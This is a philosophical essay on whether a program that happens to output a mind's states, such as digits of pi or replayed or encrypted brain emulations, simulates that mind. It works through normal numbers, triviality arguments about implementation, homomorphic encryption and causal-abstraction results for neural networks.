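# Does a program that happens to output a mind's states simulate that mind?

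## The question and the cases that raise it

Philosophers of mind disagree about what a physical thing must be like to have experiences. Brains have them, but whether a computer could is an open question. Many who believe a computer could have them think the program it runs is what matters. Programs can output long strings of numbers, and such strings can describe anything, including the successive states of a brain. A program written for another purpose might therefore, by chance, print an exact description of a mind going through an experience. Would it then be simulating that mind? And would there be a subject, meaning a being that has experiences and for whom things can go well or badly?

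In one version of the case, from an online forum discussion, a computer calculating the digits of pi reaches a run that perfectly describes the brain of a person being tortured for three seconds. The program only does arithmetic and doesn't model neurons at any level. The match is an extremely improbable accident. The question is whether any torture took place.

The first person to reply doubted it, largely because the digits describe a brain only to someone who reads them that way. The replier's desk had seven drawers and the room had nine pieces of art, and a determined enough reader could take those numbers as a report of agony too. The reply also compared the digits to a photograph, and to a person frozen solid, who does not feel frozen because nothing is happening inside them. On this view, there would be suffering if somebody loaded the digits into a brain simulator and ran it from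 that state.

That reply makes two claims. The first is that digits need a reader to interpret them, and the second is that a list is not a process. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, but explaining how requires a few terms.

### Programs, states and outputs

An algorithm is a method spelled out step by step. A program is a text that expresses an algorithm in a form a machine can carry out. A system's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For a computer, this is the contents of its memory and the instruction it has reached; for a brain, it is roughly which neurons are firing and how strongly each acts on the others. Output is whatever the machine sends out, on a screen or in a file.

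State and output are easy to confuse in the pi case. One very slow algorithm for pi adds up 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 and so on. Its states include the running total, which goes 4, 2.67, 3.47, 2.90, and the next odd number to divide by. Its output begins 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. In the thought experiment, the program's *output* matches the *states* of a brain, but the program's own states are still running totals and divisors.

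A state sequence is a list of descriptions of a system's successive states, in order, that leaves open what produced them. The generating process is the physical or computational steps that actually produce it. Two very different generating processes can yield the same state sequence, and this happens with things much simpler than brains. Take a thermostat that switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20 °C, and check it nine times:

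| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room (°C) | 18 | 19 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 19 |
| Heater | on | on | off | on | on | on | off | off | on |
| Digit of pi | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If every odd digit is read as "on" and every even digit as "off", the first nine digits of pi are a perfect log of the heater. This rule is an encoding, meaning that it assigns states of one system to symbols or physical states of another. The log leaves out counterfactuals, which are statements of what a system would have done had its input or state been different. If the room had been at 19 °C on the third check, the heater would have been on, but the third digit of pi would still have been 4.

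A system that gives the right response to every input may still work in the wrong way, or at least in a different way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) uses the example of a lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer for each possible input or input history. Such a table can give every answer that a given network would give without containing any of the mechanism the network uses to produce them.

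### Describing a process and carrying it out

A familiar objection holds that a simulated brain feels nothing, just as simulated water makes nothing wet and a simulated furnace heats nothing. The objection applies to minds the distinction between a description of a process and an occurrence of it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) sets out to answer this objection.

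Some simulations do carry out the process they simulate, though. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 has added 2 and 3. The dispute is over whether minds are more like furnaces or sums. Computational functionalism treats them like sums, holding that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, whatever the material. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe the view as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted. They cite recent work, some of it by their co-author Anil Seth, that challenges it and explores more biological alternatives. If a mind needs living tissue, there is no mind in the pi case. The puzzle is therefore most pressing for people who accept computational functionalism or can't rule it out.

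For them, the answer depends on what "carrying out" means. Philosophers say that a physical system implements an abstract computation when it really carries that computation out. Kanai and Ma contrast implementation with what they call external simulation, which needs only an observer who interprets the states of one system as standing for the states of another. Meteorologists do this when they treat the numbers in a climate model as pressures and wind speeds. Implementation requires the machine's physical states to follow one another as the computation prescribes, for every input on which the computation has an answer. Kanai and Ma don't accept a single matching run as enough, because anyone could then take a recording of some process, work out afterwards a scheme that lines it up with a computation, and claim that the process had been computing.

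By that standard, the digits of pi do not implement a thermostat or a brain. That answers the question if experience goes with implementation in this sense, but there is a reason to hesitate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an analogy from the philosopher Colin Klein. A videotape of a person's life might run through the same sequence of states as the life did without computing anything. Whether a computation takes place depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, but experience seems to depend only on what actually happens. So the definition may be a good account of computation and still be misleading about experience.

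### From a kidnapping to random bytes

The pi case starts at the strangest point. In *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, the forum user asr reaches a similar point in small steps, by describing five things someone might do to a man called John Smith.

- **A.** Kidnap him, scan his brain and torture him, then restore his mind and body to the condition they would have been in had nothing happened.
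- **B.** Scan his brain and run a detailed simulation of it under ten seconds of torture, over and over. With suitable hardware attached to the right simulated neurons, one would hear screams.
- **C.** Save each timestep of that simulation to disk. Then load the timesteps into memory one after another, each overwriting the last.
- **D.** Do the same as in C, but with each timestep encrypted by a secure cipher such as AES, and with the key lost. The key is much shorter than the data, and only one valid decryption exists.
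- **E.** Do the same as in D, but with a one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the data.

asr takes it for granted that A is wrong, even though it leaves no trace. B replaces neurons with a supercomputer, and asr can think of no moral reason to care about the difference. C is a replay: it produces a recorded state sequence again from the record, so that no state is produced by the one before it. Still, the states are the same, they come in the same order, and the outputs are the same. Programmers substitute saved results for fresh calculation all the time and regard it as a detail. D, on asr's account, is C in another data format, and it would be odd if pain depended on file formats. E only changes the cipher. No practical algorithm that lacks the keys could even tell the bytes in D from the bytes in E.

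But E amounts to repeatedly writing random bytes into memory. Wiping a hard drive by overwriting it with random data is much the same, and nobody asks whether the drive feels anything.

Scenario A is wrong, scenario E is morally insignificant, and none of the four steps between them seems to make a moral difference. These claims cannot all be true. asr concludes that either the torture in A is acceptable or some two neighbouring scenarios differ morally, and likes neither option. Surely the second is right, but it is hard to say which two scenarios differ and to give a reason that would still seem like a good one to someone who didn't know where the argument was heading.

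People who replied to the post disagreed about where the break comes. Several put it between B and C, because they thought any suffering took place while the computer was working out the states, and that streaming the results back from disk added none. Another was confident that any process that computes all and only the states of John's brain during an experience involves John having that experience, however the machine stores or represents those states. This leaves open whether loading a state from disk counts as computing it, which is most of the problem. One person had started to care less at B, while another found even E troubling and asked where the information about the torture had come from.

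C, D and E all start from a record that exists because somebody once ran B, so a reader who is disturbed by C may be reacting to B. In the pi case, the digits are as inert as the file on the disk, but nobody simulated anyone to get them.

The scenarios are also less remote than they sound, at least in terms of storage. asr assumed about 120 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and one byte for each, which makes 120 terabytes per timestep. With a timestep every millisecond, that is 120 petabytes per second of simulated life, or 1.2 exabytes for ten seconds. asr called this a lot of data but not unthinkably beyond what one could buy. One commenter doubted that a single byte could capture the state of a synapse, and another said a full account would have to include much more, because neurons switch genes on in response to the chemicals that reach them. asr meant the figure only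 as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even if it is far too low, storage alone seems a poor reason to dismiss C as physically impossible.

### Why the example is about torture

asr chose an ethical example on purpose, to show that the puzzle is about more than terminology. Two people who argue over whether a replay is "conscious" may agree about everything that happens in the machine and differ only in how they use the word. If the question is whether to stop the machine, they have to do different things. One commenter suggested putting a price on it. Suppose you are John Smith and you learn of the plan beforehand: how much would you pay to prevent A, how much to prevent B, and so on down to E? The same commenter admitted that the answers would vary with who knew about it and what they knew, and that some people would pay nothing even to prevent A, given that it leaves no trace.

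Another commenter asked what John Smith should *expect*, which is harder to avoid answering. A person can coherently care less and less about a system as it becomes less biological and more encrypted. But it is much less clear what it would mean for a system to contribute less and less to what one expects to feel tomorrow.

Some participants in the discussion of the pi case complained that the torture was irrelevant. If the real question is whether a flipbook (a stack of pages with one brain state on each) could be conscious, they thought people should discuss that directly. Someone answered that people at least have to make a decision to answer a moral question, whereas to answer the other they only have to sort cases under a badly specified concept. The reply, which seems right, was that most people would make the decision by consulting the same concept. Having to decide makes the case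 harder to dismiss, but it supplies no criterion, and the horror of the example can make a weak argument feel stronger than it is. Three seconds of somebody eating an apple would raise the question of whether there is a subject at all just as well. In the discussion of *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, one participant found the torture distasteful and wanted to talk about "some experience X" instead. Another concluded, after a couple of days' thought, that moral intuition doesn't work on such cases.

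### What could decide it

The replies to both puzzles appeal, often without saying so, to different things that might settle whether anyone has suffered. There are five main candidates:

- **The sequence.** There is a subject wherever the right state sequence exists, in whatever form.
- **The reading.** There is a subject only where an encoding, or someone who uses one, turns the symbols into the states of a mind.
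- **The algorithm.** There is a subject only where a machine runs the computation that the brain runs.
- **The causal links.** There is a subject only where each state brings about the next in the way that one brain state brings about another.
- **The intention or origin.** Whether there is a subject depends on what the program's author meant it to do, or on where its output came from.

If the sequence alone determines whether a program simulates a mind, someone suffers as soon as the computed digits of pi match a suffering mind's states. If the algorithm or the causal links determine it, nobody suffers, because the machine is only adding fractions. The other two candidates make the answer depend at least partly on facts outside the machine, such as who reads the digits or why anyone wanted them.

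## How a mind's states could turn up in the digits of a number

The pi case assumes that the digits of pi will include a description of a brain if the program runs for long enough. This doesn't follow from the fact that pi goes on forever without repeating, which is the reason people usually give. The number 0.101001000100001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, also never repeats, yet it contains no 2 and never has two 1s in a row. The thought experiment requires a number whose digits contain the particular string that describes the brain, and a number that contains every finite string would be enough.

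### Normal numbers

A number is normal in base 10 if, in the long run, each digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and each string of k digits 1/10ᵏ of the time. In base 2, each string of k bits appears 1/2ᵏ of the time. The mathematician Émile Borel gave the general definition in 1909. *Digits of pi* (2025) points out that the definition lets strings overlap, so 1415 contains the pairs 14, 41 and 15. A normal number contains every finite string infinitely often, because a string that stopped appearing would have a long-run frequency of zero.

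Borel also proved that almost all real numbers are normal, meaning that a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is normal with probability 1. Proving that a particular number is normal is much harder. Mathematicians widely believe that pi is normal, but no proof is known (Razeto and Rossi, *Can π generate itself?*, 2026). The question is also open for e and the square root of 2 (*Hausdorff's forgotten proof that almost all numbers are normal*, 2021).

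Cook (2026) reports in *Irrationality exponent of π* that OpenAI has published a proof that pi's irrationality exponent is 2, the same as for almost all real numbers. The exponent measures how closely fractions can approximate a number relative to the size of their denominators. This result limits how long a run of zeros in pi can be relative to the number of digits before it. But a number within that limit could still stop using the digit 7 at some point, so the result doesn't settle whether pi contains every finite sequence of digits.

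The evidence that pi is normal comes from counting its digits. In *Digit Statistics of the First 22.4 Trillion Decimal Digits of Pi*, Trueb (2016) checked every string of up to three digits and found frequencies consistent with normality. Razeto and Rossi used blocks of digits from the first 314 trillion, the record at the end of 2025, as the coordinates of points in a square and counted how many fell inside a quarter circle. If the digits behave like random ones, the share should be close to π/4. The count gave an estimate for pi of 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035, which is compatible with the true value. They also counted seven-digit numbers and found no bias. But no finite count can prove normality, and a description of a brain's states would be far longer than seven digits.

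The thought experiment can avoid the open question by using a different number. In 1933 D. G. Champernowne published the number 0.123456789101112…, whose digits list the positive integers in order. It contains every finite string of digits, because putting a 1 in front of any string gives an integer that appears in the list. The 1 is needed in case the string begins with a zero.

A program that prints Champernowne's number just prints the whole numbers in order. If it ran forever, it would certainly print a description of John Smith being tortured, in any format chosen beforehand. Using pi makes the example sound deeper than it is, perhaps because pi's digits look as though they might contain a hidden message, which nobody expects from a program that counts.

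### A two-bit machine in pi

A brain is too big to look for, but a smaller system will do. Kanai and Ma describe a machine with two internal bits, x and y, and one input bit, u. At each step, the new x is the old y, and the new y is the old x XOR u:

x′ = y
y′ = x XOR u

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If u stays at 0, then x XOR u equals x, so the machine swaps its two bits at every step. Starting from 01, it goes to 10, then back to 01, then to 10. Joined in order, these four states form the string 01100110.

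That string is easier to find in pi if we start from base 16, where each digit stands for four bits. The fractional part of pi begins 243F6A88 85A308D3 13198A2E. In binary, the string 01100110 first appears at bits 75 to 82 after the point, inside the digits 198 in the third group.

| Bits of pi | 75–76 | 77–78 | 79–80 | 81–82 | 83–84 | 85–86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
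| Machine, u = 0 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 |

The match covers four states and then fails. We could extend it by supposing that the input switched to 1 just before the fifth state, since the machine would then have gone from 10 to 00. But the match would fail at the sixth state, because the new x after 00 must be 0 whatever the input is, and the next pair in pi begins with a 1.

A match that starts at bit 75 of pi and ends at bit 82 is not very surprising, since a random stream of bits would contain the string by then roughly one time in four. Each starting place in a random stream has a 1 in 256 chance of beginning a given eight-bit string, which suggests an average wait of about 256 bits. The exact average for this string, counted to the end of the match, is 274 bits. It is a little longer because the string's first four bits are the same as its last four, so its occurrences tend to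 bunch together and leave larger gaps elsewhere.

The match is certain in the binary version of Champernowne's number. Putting a 1 in front of the string gives 101100110, which is 358, so the string must appear by the time the list has included 358. It appears much sooner, at bits 164 to 171, where 37 (100101) is followed by 38 (100110).

The waiting times for pi rest on a stronger assumption than normality, which concerns only long-run frequencies. If somebody replaced the first trillion bits of a normal number with zeros, the number would still be normal, but 01100110 could not appear before the last of those zeros. An estimate of *where* a string first appears therefore treats the digits of pi as random. Each digit is actually fixed by the value of pi, but the counts so far give no reason to expect the estimate to be badly wrong.

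### From two bits to a brain

The expected position of a string of n bits is on the order of 2ⁿ. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* gives a figure of 120 terabytes per millisecond, which is 9.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so three seconds take about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ bits. The expected position of a particular three-second sequence is therefore on the order of 2 to the power of 2.9 × 10¹⁸.

Written out in decimal, that position would have about 870 quadrillion digits. The 2025 record for pi, which took about 102 days to compute, is 314 trillion digits long, a number that itself has only fifteen digits. Razeto and Rossi give the size of the published record as just over 130 terabytes. That is barely enough to describe one millisecond of one brain, even if every digit matched the description. The longest string chosen in advance that one could reasonably hope to find in the record is about 50 bits long, enough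 for 25 states of the two-bit machine.

A better storage estimate would not change the conclusion. A higher estimate would only make the wait longer. Most of the recorded detail may make no difference to what the person feels, in which case many slightly different sequences would do equally well. But even if only one bit in a million matters, the target is still 2.9 × 10¹² bits long, and its expected position is a number with about 870 billion digits.

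Matches that break off are also far more common than matches that last. After the two-bit machine's fourth state, a random stream has a 1 in 4 chance of supplying the right fifth state. After two seconds of a perfect brain description, the chance of one more correct millisecond is 1 in 2^(9.6 × 10¹⁴). If the digits match by accident, two seconds of agreement give a reader no reason to expect a third.

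### Pointing to the place

Suppose someone had a device that could print the digits of pi starting from any position. They could produce the description of John Smith's three seconds by typing in the position where it starts. How many digits would they have to type?

A number close to 2ⁿ takes about n bits to write down. The position of the brain sequence would therefore take about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ bits, or 360 petabytes, which is as long as the sequence itself. In the small case, the match starts at bit 75, which is 1001011 in binary. Locating the eight-bit string therefore takes seven bits, plus more to specify where it ends.

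Most strings, like these examples, do not turn up early, and a counting argument shows why. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, but the first 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ starting places in any number, normal or not, can hold at most 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ of them, one for each place. So at most one string in 1,024 has a position at least ten bits shorter than the string itself, and at most one in about a million has a position at least twenty bits shorter.

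The binary version of Champernowne's number writes out the whole numbers in order, and directions for finding a string in it already contain the string. For example, one copy of 01100110 is certain to appear where 358 is written, because 358 in binary is 101100110, the same string with a 1 in front. Directions to a place in pi look more informative only because their digits don't resemble the string.

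So whoever points to the place in pi supplies nearly all the information. The position is like a very long encryption key. One commenter on asr's puzzle said that as an encryption key grows, more of what makes the data a mind rather than a random computation is in the key.

The position of a sequence of states in pi can be a much longer description than necessary. "Start at 01 and swap the bits at every step until there are a million states" describes two million bits in one sentence. Writing down the position of those bits in pi would normally take about two million bits, because pi's digits are unrelated to the rule that generates the states. A brain is regular too, so its starting state, its inputs and the laws it follows would probably describe it far more briefly than a list of every synapse at every millisecond. One could search pi for that shorter description instead, but somebody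 would then have to run the simulation to get the rest of the states.

This is a good argument against saying that pi contains *information about* John Smith, but a weaker one against saying that there is a subject in the digits. A prisoner on an uncharted island suffers whether or not anyone can give the island's coordinates. Someone who believes that the right state sequence is enough for a subject can likewise say that the length of the address affects only how hard the subject is to find, not whether it exists. The calculation shows that nothing about pi singles out this stretch of digits, but not that a stretch must be singled out to contain a subject.

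### What rarity leaves open

The three-second sequence is so unlikely to turn up in practice that nobody who computes pi needs to worry about it. Anyone who did find a perfect match should suspect almost any other explanation before coincidence, such as a bug, a hoax, or a program that had secretly simulated a brain and copied the result into its output. In any realistic situation where a machine printed a detailed record of a person in pain, there would be a good chance that the record came from a person in pain. Our intuitions about the case may reflect that chance, and it is hard to ignore it as the thought experiment requires.

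If pi is normal, all strings of the same length appear equally often in its digits in the long run. Any particular record of three blissful seconds therefore appears as often as any particular record of the same length in which somebody suffers or eats an apple, and as often as each of the far more numerous strings of that length that describe nothing. Bliss and pain may not be equally common in total, since there may be more ways for a brain to be in one condition than in the other. Still, someone who thinks the digits contain a victim should accept that they also contain a great many happy people.

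The original question still needs an answer, because a theory of which things have experiences should apply to the pi case even if the case never arises, just as a theory of gravity applies to a Moon twice as heavy. A match between digits and states is rare for brains only because brains take so many bits to describe. The states of Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine are in pi, and anyone can check them by hand. If producing the right states in the right order were enough to run a machine, then a program that prints the first 82 binary places of pi would have run theirs for three steps, beginning at bit 75.

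## Whether a sequence describes a mind without a reader

Someone who reads the bits of pi in pairs, with x first and y second, will find the states of Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine. This convention is simple, and anyone could have chosen it before looking at the bits. But no list of symbols describes anything without some encoding, and if any encoding is allowed, almost any object describes almost anything. This triviality argument is the main reason to doubt that a sequence could contain a subject by itself.

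### Pairing a clock with a machine

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), although Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace the idea back to Ian Hinckfuss. Putnam's target was the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. He argued that every ordinary object implements every such machine:

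1. Take an object, such as a rock, and a period of time. Cut the period into as many intervals as the automaton's run has states.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because light, heat and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly. Call its condition in the first interval s₁, in the second s₂, and so on.
3. If the run calls for state A in the first and third intervals, define A, for this rock, as "s₁ or s₃". Define the other states in the same way.

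The rock now goes through the whole run without error. In a sense it does so lawfully, because physics takes the rock from s₁ to s₂ and therefore from A to the next state.

A clock makes a simpler example than a rock. If the input to the two-bit machine stays at 1, the machine goes from 00 to 01, 11, 10 and back to 00. That is a run of four steps, and it can be paired with four minutes on a clock. So can the run with the input at 0:

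| Clock | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with u = 1 | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 |
| Run with u = 0 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 | 01 |

In the first pairing, "00" means "12:00 or 12:04". In the second, "01" means "12:00, 12:02 or 12:04". The machine has four starting states and two possible inputs at each of four steps, so it has 64 possible runs. The clock fits all of them equally well, along with 960 sequences of five states that the machine could never go through.

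John Searle made the same point about a wall in a 1990 lecture. He said the wall behind him contained a pattern of molecular movements with the same structure as the word processor WordStar, and that if the wall was big enough, it was running every other program too, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle concluded that physics alone doesn't determine what a thing computes, and that observers assign computations to things.

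Most philosophers who resist this conclusion say that the clock fails the counterfactual requirement, since its hands would have moved the same way whatever the machine's input had been. Someone who thinks the sequence alone is enough can't give that answer, because a list of states contains no counterfactuals. If it is enough that some encoding exists, the pi program doesn't need its astronomically unlikely match either. Three seconds of John Smith's brain, at one state per millisecond, make 3,000 states. Any program that passes through 3,000 different states would then describe his torture, under an encoding that pairs the program's first state with his brain's first state, its second with the second, and so on.

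### Encrypted states

Encryption lets us measure the freedom to choose an encoding. Decrypting a file means applying an encoding to it, and the length of the key limits how many encodings are available.

AES, the cipher in asr's scenario D, uses a key of at most 256 bits, so there are at most 2²⁵⁶ ways to decrypt the file. By asr's estimate, ten seconds of John Smith's brain take up 9.6 × 10¹⁸ bits. A wrong key produces what looks like random data, and random data almost never looks like a working brain. Suppose physiology determined only one bit in a million. A random file would still have to match 9.6 × 10¹² bits by chance, which is extremely unlikely to happen even in 2²⁵⁶ attempts. So the file almost surely decrypts to only one brain, even if everybody has lost the key. In 1949, Claude Shannon worked out how long an encrypted message has to be before only one key decrypts it into something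 meaningful, and a record of a brain passes that length well within its first millisecond.

The one-time pad in scenario E instead combines each bit of the record with its own bit of the key by XOR. If the record is 00 01 11 10, the start of the machine's run with the input at 1, and the key is 10 11 01 00, then the encrypted file is 10 10 10 10. Applying the key again recovers the record. But the key 11 00 11 00 turns the same file into 01 10 01 10, the run with the input at 0. For any record of the same length as the file, combining the two by XOR gives a key that extracts that record. The file therefore gives no information about which run was encrypted.

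The data and the key together determine one record, so perhaps the mind is in the pair, but it is hard to say what makes two strings a pair. If they have to be near each other, somebody could end John Smith's experience by carrying a disk out of the room. If they only have to exist somewhere, every two strings of equal length form a pair, including a blank disk and a plain record of John Smith's brain, even though the blank disk changes nothing in the record. If somebody has to combine them, the result is an ordinary decrypted record, which raises the same question about records again. One file can also belong to several pairs, so if two disks hold the two keys above, the file is part of two different runs at once. And because XOR treats the two strings alike, the choice of which to call the key is arbitrary if each is random when taken alone.

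This gives a principled place to put a break in asr's ladder, because the bytes determine a brain in D but not in E. The lack of a practical test is awkward for anyone who has to act on the distinction, but a fact can exist without being detectable. The proposal has a more serious weakness, which is that it specifies only which brain the bytes describe and gives no reason to think that describing a brain produces a subject.

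### Computing without decrypting

So far the encrypted data have sat on a disk or passed through memory from a recording. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. The two-bit machine can do a simple version of this. Start it at 10 instead of 00, keep the input at 1, and decrypt what it holds with a key that alternates between 10 and 01:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
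|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine holds | 10 | 00 | 01 | 11 |
| Key | 10 | 01 | 10 | 01 |
| Decrypted | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |

The machine has computed the run that starts at 00 without ever holding the decrypted states in the right order. The key has to swap its bits at each step because the machine swaps its own. This only works because XOR is the one operation the machine performs on its bits. Most programs also need operations such as AND, and Craig Gentry's 2009 doctoral thesis presented the first scheme that could handle any program. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023) describes how people use such schemes. A client sends a server encrypted data and an evaluation key, which lets the server process the data without decrypting it. The server sends back an encrypted answer, and nobody who inspects its circuits can see what it was working on.

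Suppose the server simulates John Smith's brain in this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has raised the case in which the decryption key is in another galaxy, or in which somebody has deleted it. This case is harder than D because the server computes each encrypted state from the one before. Deleting the key changes nothing on the server. If there is a subject only while some reader could decode the states, then someone in another galaxy could end John Smith's pain by deleting the key, with no signal passing between them. That seems like a good reason to reject the view that a subject requires an actual reader, or even just someone with practical access to the key. The remaining view is that some suitable encoding has to exist, and that most encodings aren't suitable.

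### Which encodings are allowed

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson discusses the claim that a waterfall plays chess, because someone could encode a chess position in the water at the top and read off a good move at the bottom. He proposes testing this claim by comparing two chess programs, one that can use the waterfall and one that can't. If turning the position into water and the water back into a move takes as much computing as finding the move unaided, the waterfall contributes nothing, because the encoding does the computing needed to choose the move.

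The clock fails this test. Its encoding is a table that lists the machine's state at each minute, so the table already contains the run. With a brain in place of the two-bit machine, the table would be the recording from scenario C, and the clock would add only the time. The homomorphic server does much better. Decoding a state is routine for anyone with the key, while computing a brain's next state takes the server a huge amount of work that the decoder doesn't have to repeat.

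The pi case is less clear. The encoding is as simple as it could be, since the digits match a format that people could have chosen beforehand, which makes them a better candidate than the drawers and pictures in the forum reply. Specifying where the match begins, though, takes an enormous number of bits, so a limit on encodings rules out the digits of pi only if finding the match counts as part of reading it. It probably should count, because otherwise someone could replace any complicated encoding with a simple one and a very long list of places to look. But someone who thinks a mind can exist without a reader may well think that nobody has to find it either.

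Any such limit also needs a threshold. The complexity of an encoding is a matter of degree, whereas most people think that somebody either is or isn't in pain, though they may be wrong. In practice, the cases people argue about differ so much in complexity that the exact threshold hardly matters. The homomorphic server needs a key that fits on a memory stick, while the clock needs a table as long as the whole record.

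Others try to limit what counts as a state instead. "12:00 or 12:04" is an odd state, since no law of physics treats those two times as alike. The philosopher David Chalmers required the parts of an abstract state to correspond to separate parts of the object, so a state with two bits needs two components that can vary independently, which a clock with one hand doesn't have. Gualtiero Piccinini groups physical conditions by how the mechanism responds to them. If a transistor responds the same way to every voltage within a range, those voltages count as the same state, whatever anyone calls them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* presents the dispute as one over whether the method a machine is using depends on the observer, as Putnam and Searle hold, or on the machine's causes or mechanisms, as Chalmers and Piccinini hold.

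### Every network and every algorithm

A result about neural networks has revived the triviality argument in a stronger form, after many philosophers assumed that requirements of this kind had refuted it. Researchers who want to know what algorithm a network uses often look for a causal abstraction, a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's steps under which changing the activity has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They might run the network on two different inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This test is much stricter than the one Putnam applied to a rock.

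In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, such an abstraction exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable. No layer of the network may lose information about the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must have enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps, and it must already solve the task that the algorithm solves.

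The slogan that every network implements every algorithm makes the last condition easy to miss. The theorem means that if a network gets the answers right, this test doesn't settle how it gets them. It doesn't imply that a network that recognises cats can also play chess. Similarly, for automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that an object implements every automaton whose outward behaviour it shares.

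Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the models had to name the recipient. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Yet a sufficiently complicated map matched an algorithm for the task perfectly to models of every size before training, when their parameters were still random. Linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the network's activity, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. In a separate task about whether pairs of objects were the same, the match for one of the three algorithms stayed at around 50% even with complicated maps, apparently because the maps still weren't powerful enough.

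The most natural explanation, which is Aaronson's, is that an untrained network scrambles its input without losing it, so a powerful enough map can unscramble the input and do the task itself. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, since it uses complete information about the network and might not work on untested inputs. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map can be before it no longer reflects what the network does.

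Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the loose definition. On their account, an unrestricted map provides a way to control the network, at least in principle, so the network implements the algorithm. Most such claims explain very little. The useful maps are those that help predict how a system will handle new inputs or further training, and which maps are useful may vary with the kind of system and what people want to explain.

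This is a sensible policy for cognitive science, but it can't settle whether John Smith is in pain, because that can't depend on what a researcher wants to predict. If only explanatory interests separate good maps from bad ones, a computational functionalist must either accept every map or find some other fact that separates them. That fact could be simplicity or the way the mechanism sorts its own states, but the definition of implementation includes neither.

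### Stoica's rival readings

Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica, a physicist, thinks the ambiguity rules out the idea that minds are computations. He starts with a device whose pointer moves only when a knob and a switch are both in particular positions. The device computes AND if those positions and the moved pointer all mean "true", and OR if they all mean "false". It can be labeled in eight ways, which Stoica considers equally valid.

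He then proves that if a program keeps its input in memory and has a running clock, one can always reinterpret its final state for one input as its final state for any other. The two-bit machine with its alternating key is similar. It went through 10, 00, 01 and 11, but a different key would make this a run from any of the four starting states.

Stoica also wrote a program to demonstrate the idea. Two friends want to divide three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. The program checks only one division, in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. Stoica then applies a mathematical transformation to this result to get the result for any other division, including the fair ones. He takes this as experimental proof that the program was also carrying out the other computations, in encrypted form.

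To get the result for the division in which the second friend receives the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, the transformation starts with 60 cents and subtracts twice the value of each coin that changes hands. That gives 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, so the division is fair. This subtraction is the calculation for the new division, since the transformation contains both the values of the coins and the choice of who gets them. Stoica considers a similar objection, that the transformation merely undoes the first computation and performs another, and replies that it acts in a single step. But even in a single step, the arithmetic happens in the transformation and not in the original program. He also concedes that extracting the results for all divisions takes time proportional to their number, as one would expect if each extraction computed its own result.

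Stoica argues that if minds are computations, one brain supports a vast number of them at once, one for each reading. Most of these minds hold highly inconsistent beliefs, because there are far more ways to be inconsistent than consistent. If they were all genuine, you would almost certainly be one of the inconsistent ones. Since you are reasonably coherent, he concludes that the extra minds aren't genuine, that minds are not computations, and that a simulated mind is not a mind.

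Only the first of these conclusions seems to follow. The argument works well against the view that every reading of a brain yields a mind. It doesn't work against someone who allows only simple readings, or readings that follow the brain's own mechanism, because their view never implied the extra minds. Stoica answers that such restrictions would wreck computer science, because a universal computer has to be able to imitate machines whose internal structure is nothing like its own. A universal computer does need that ability, but the ability doesn't depend on allowing every possible encoding. An ordinary computer imitates another machine through a fixed and fairly short set of rules, which the programmer writes before knowing how the run will go. Banning tables drawn up after the run would therefore not stop computers from imitating other machines.

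### Whether computation needs an interpreter

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the search for the right encoding is a mistake from the start. He holds that physical processes are continuous and that computation exists only where someone, whom he calls a mapmaker, has divided them into a finite set of meaningful symbols. The mapmaker has to be conscious, because the concepts that the symbols stand for come from experience. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it.

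Lerchner anticipates the reply that transistors divide up their own voltages. He grants that a transistor settles into stable conditions without help, and calls this discretisation. Treating one of these conditions as the symbol "1" is a further step, which he calls alphabetisation and which only a mapmaker can perform. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit, but it makes no difference to the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. A logic gate in a simulated brain switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, never because something hurts, and it would do so whatever the symbols meant.

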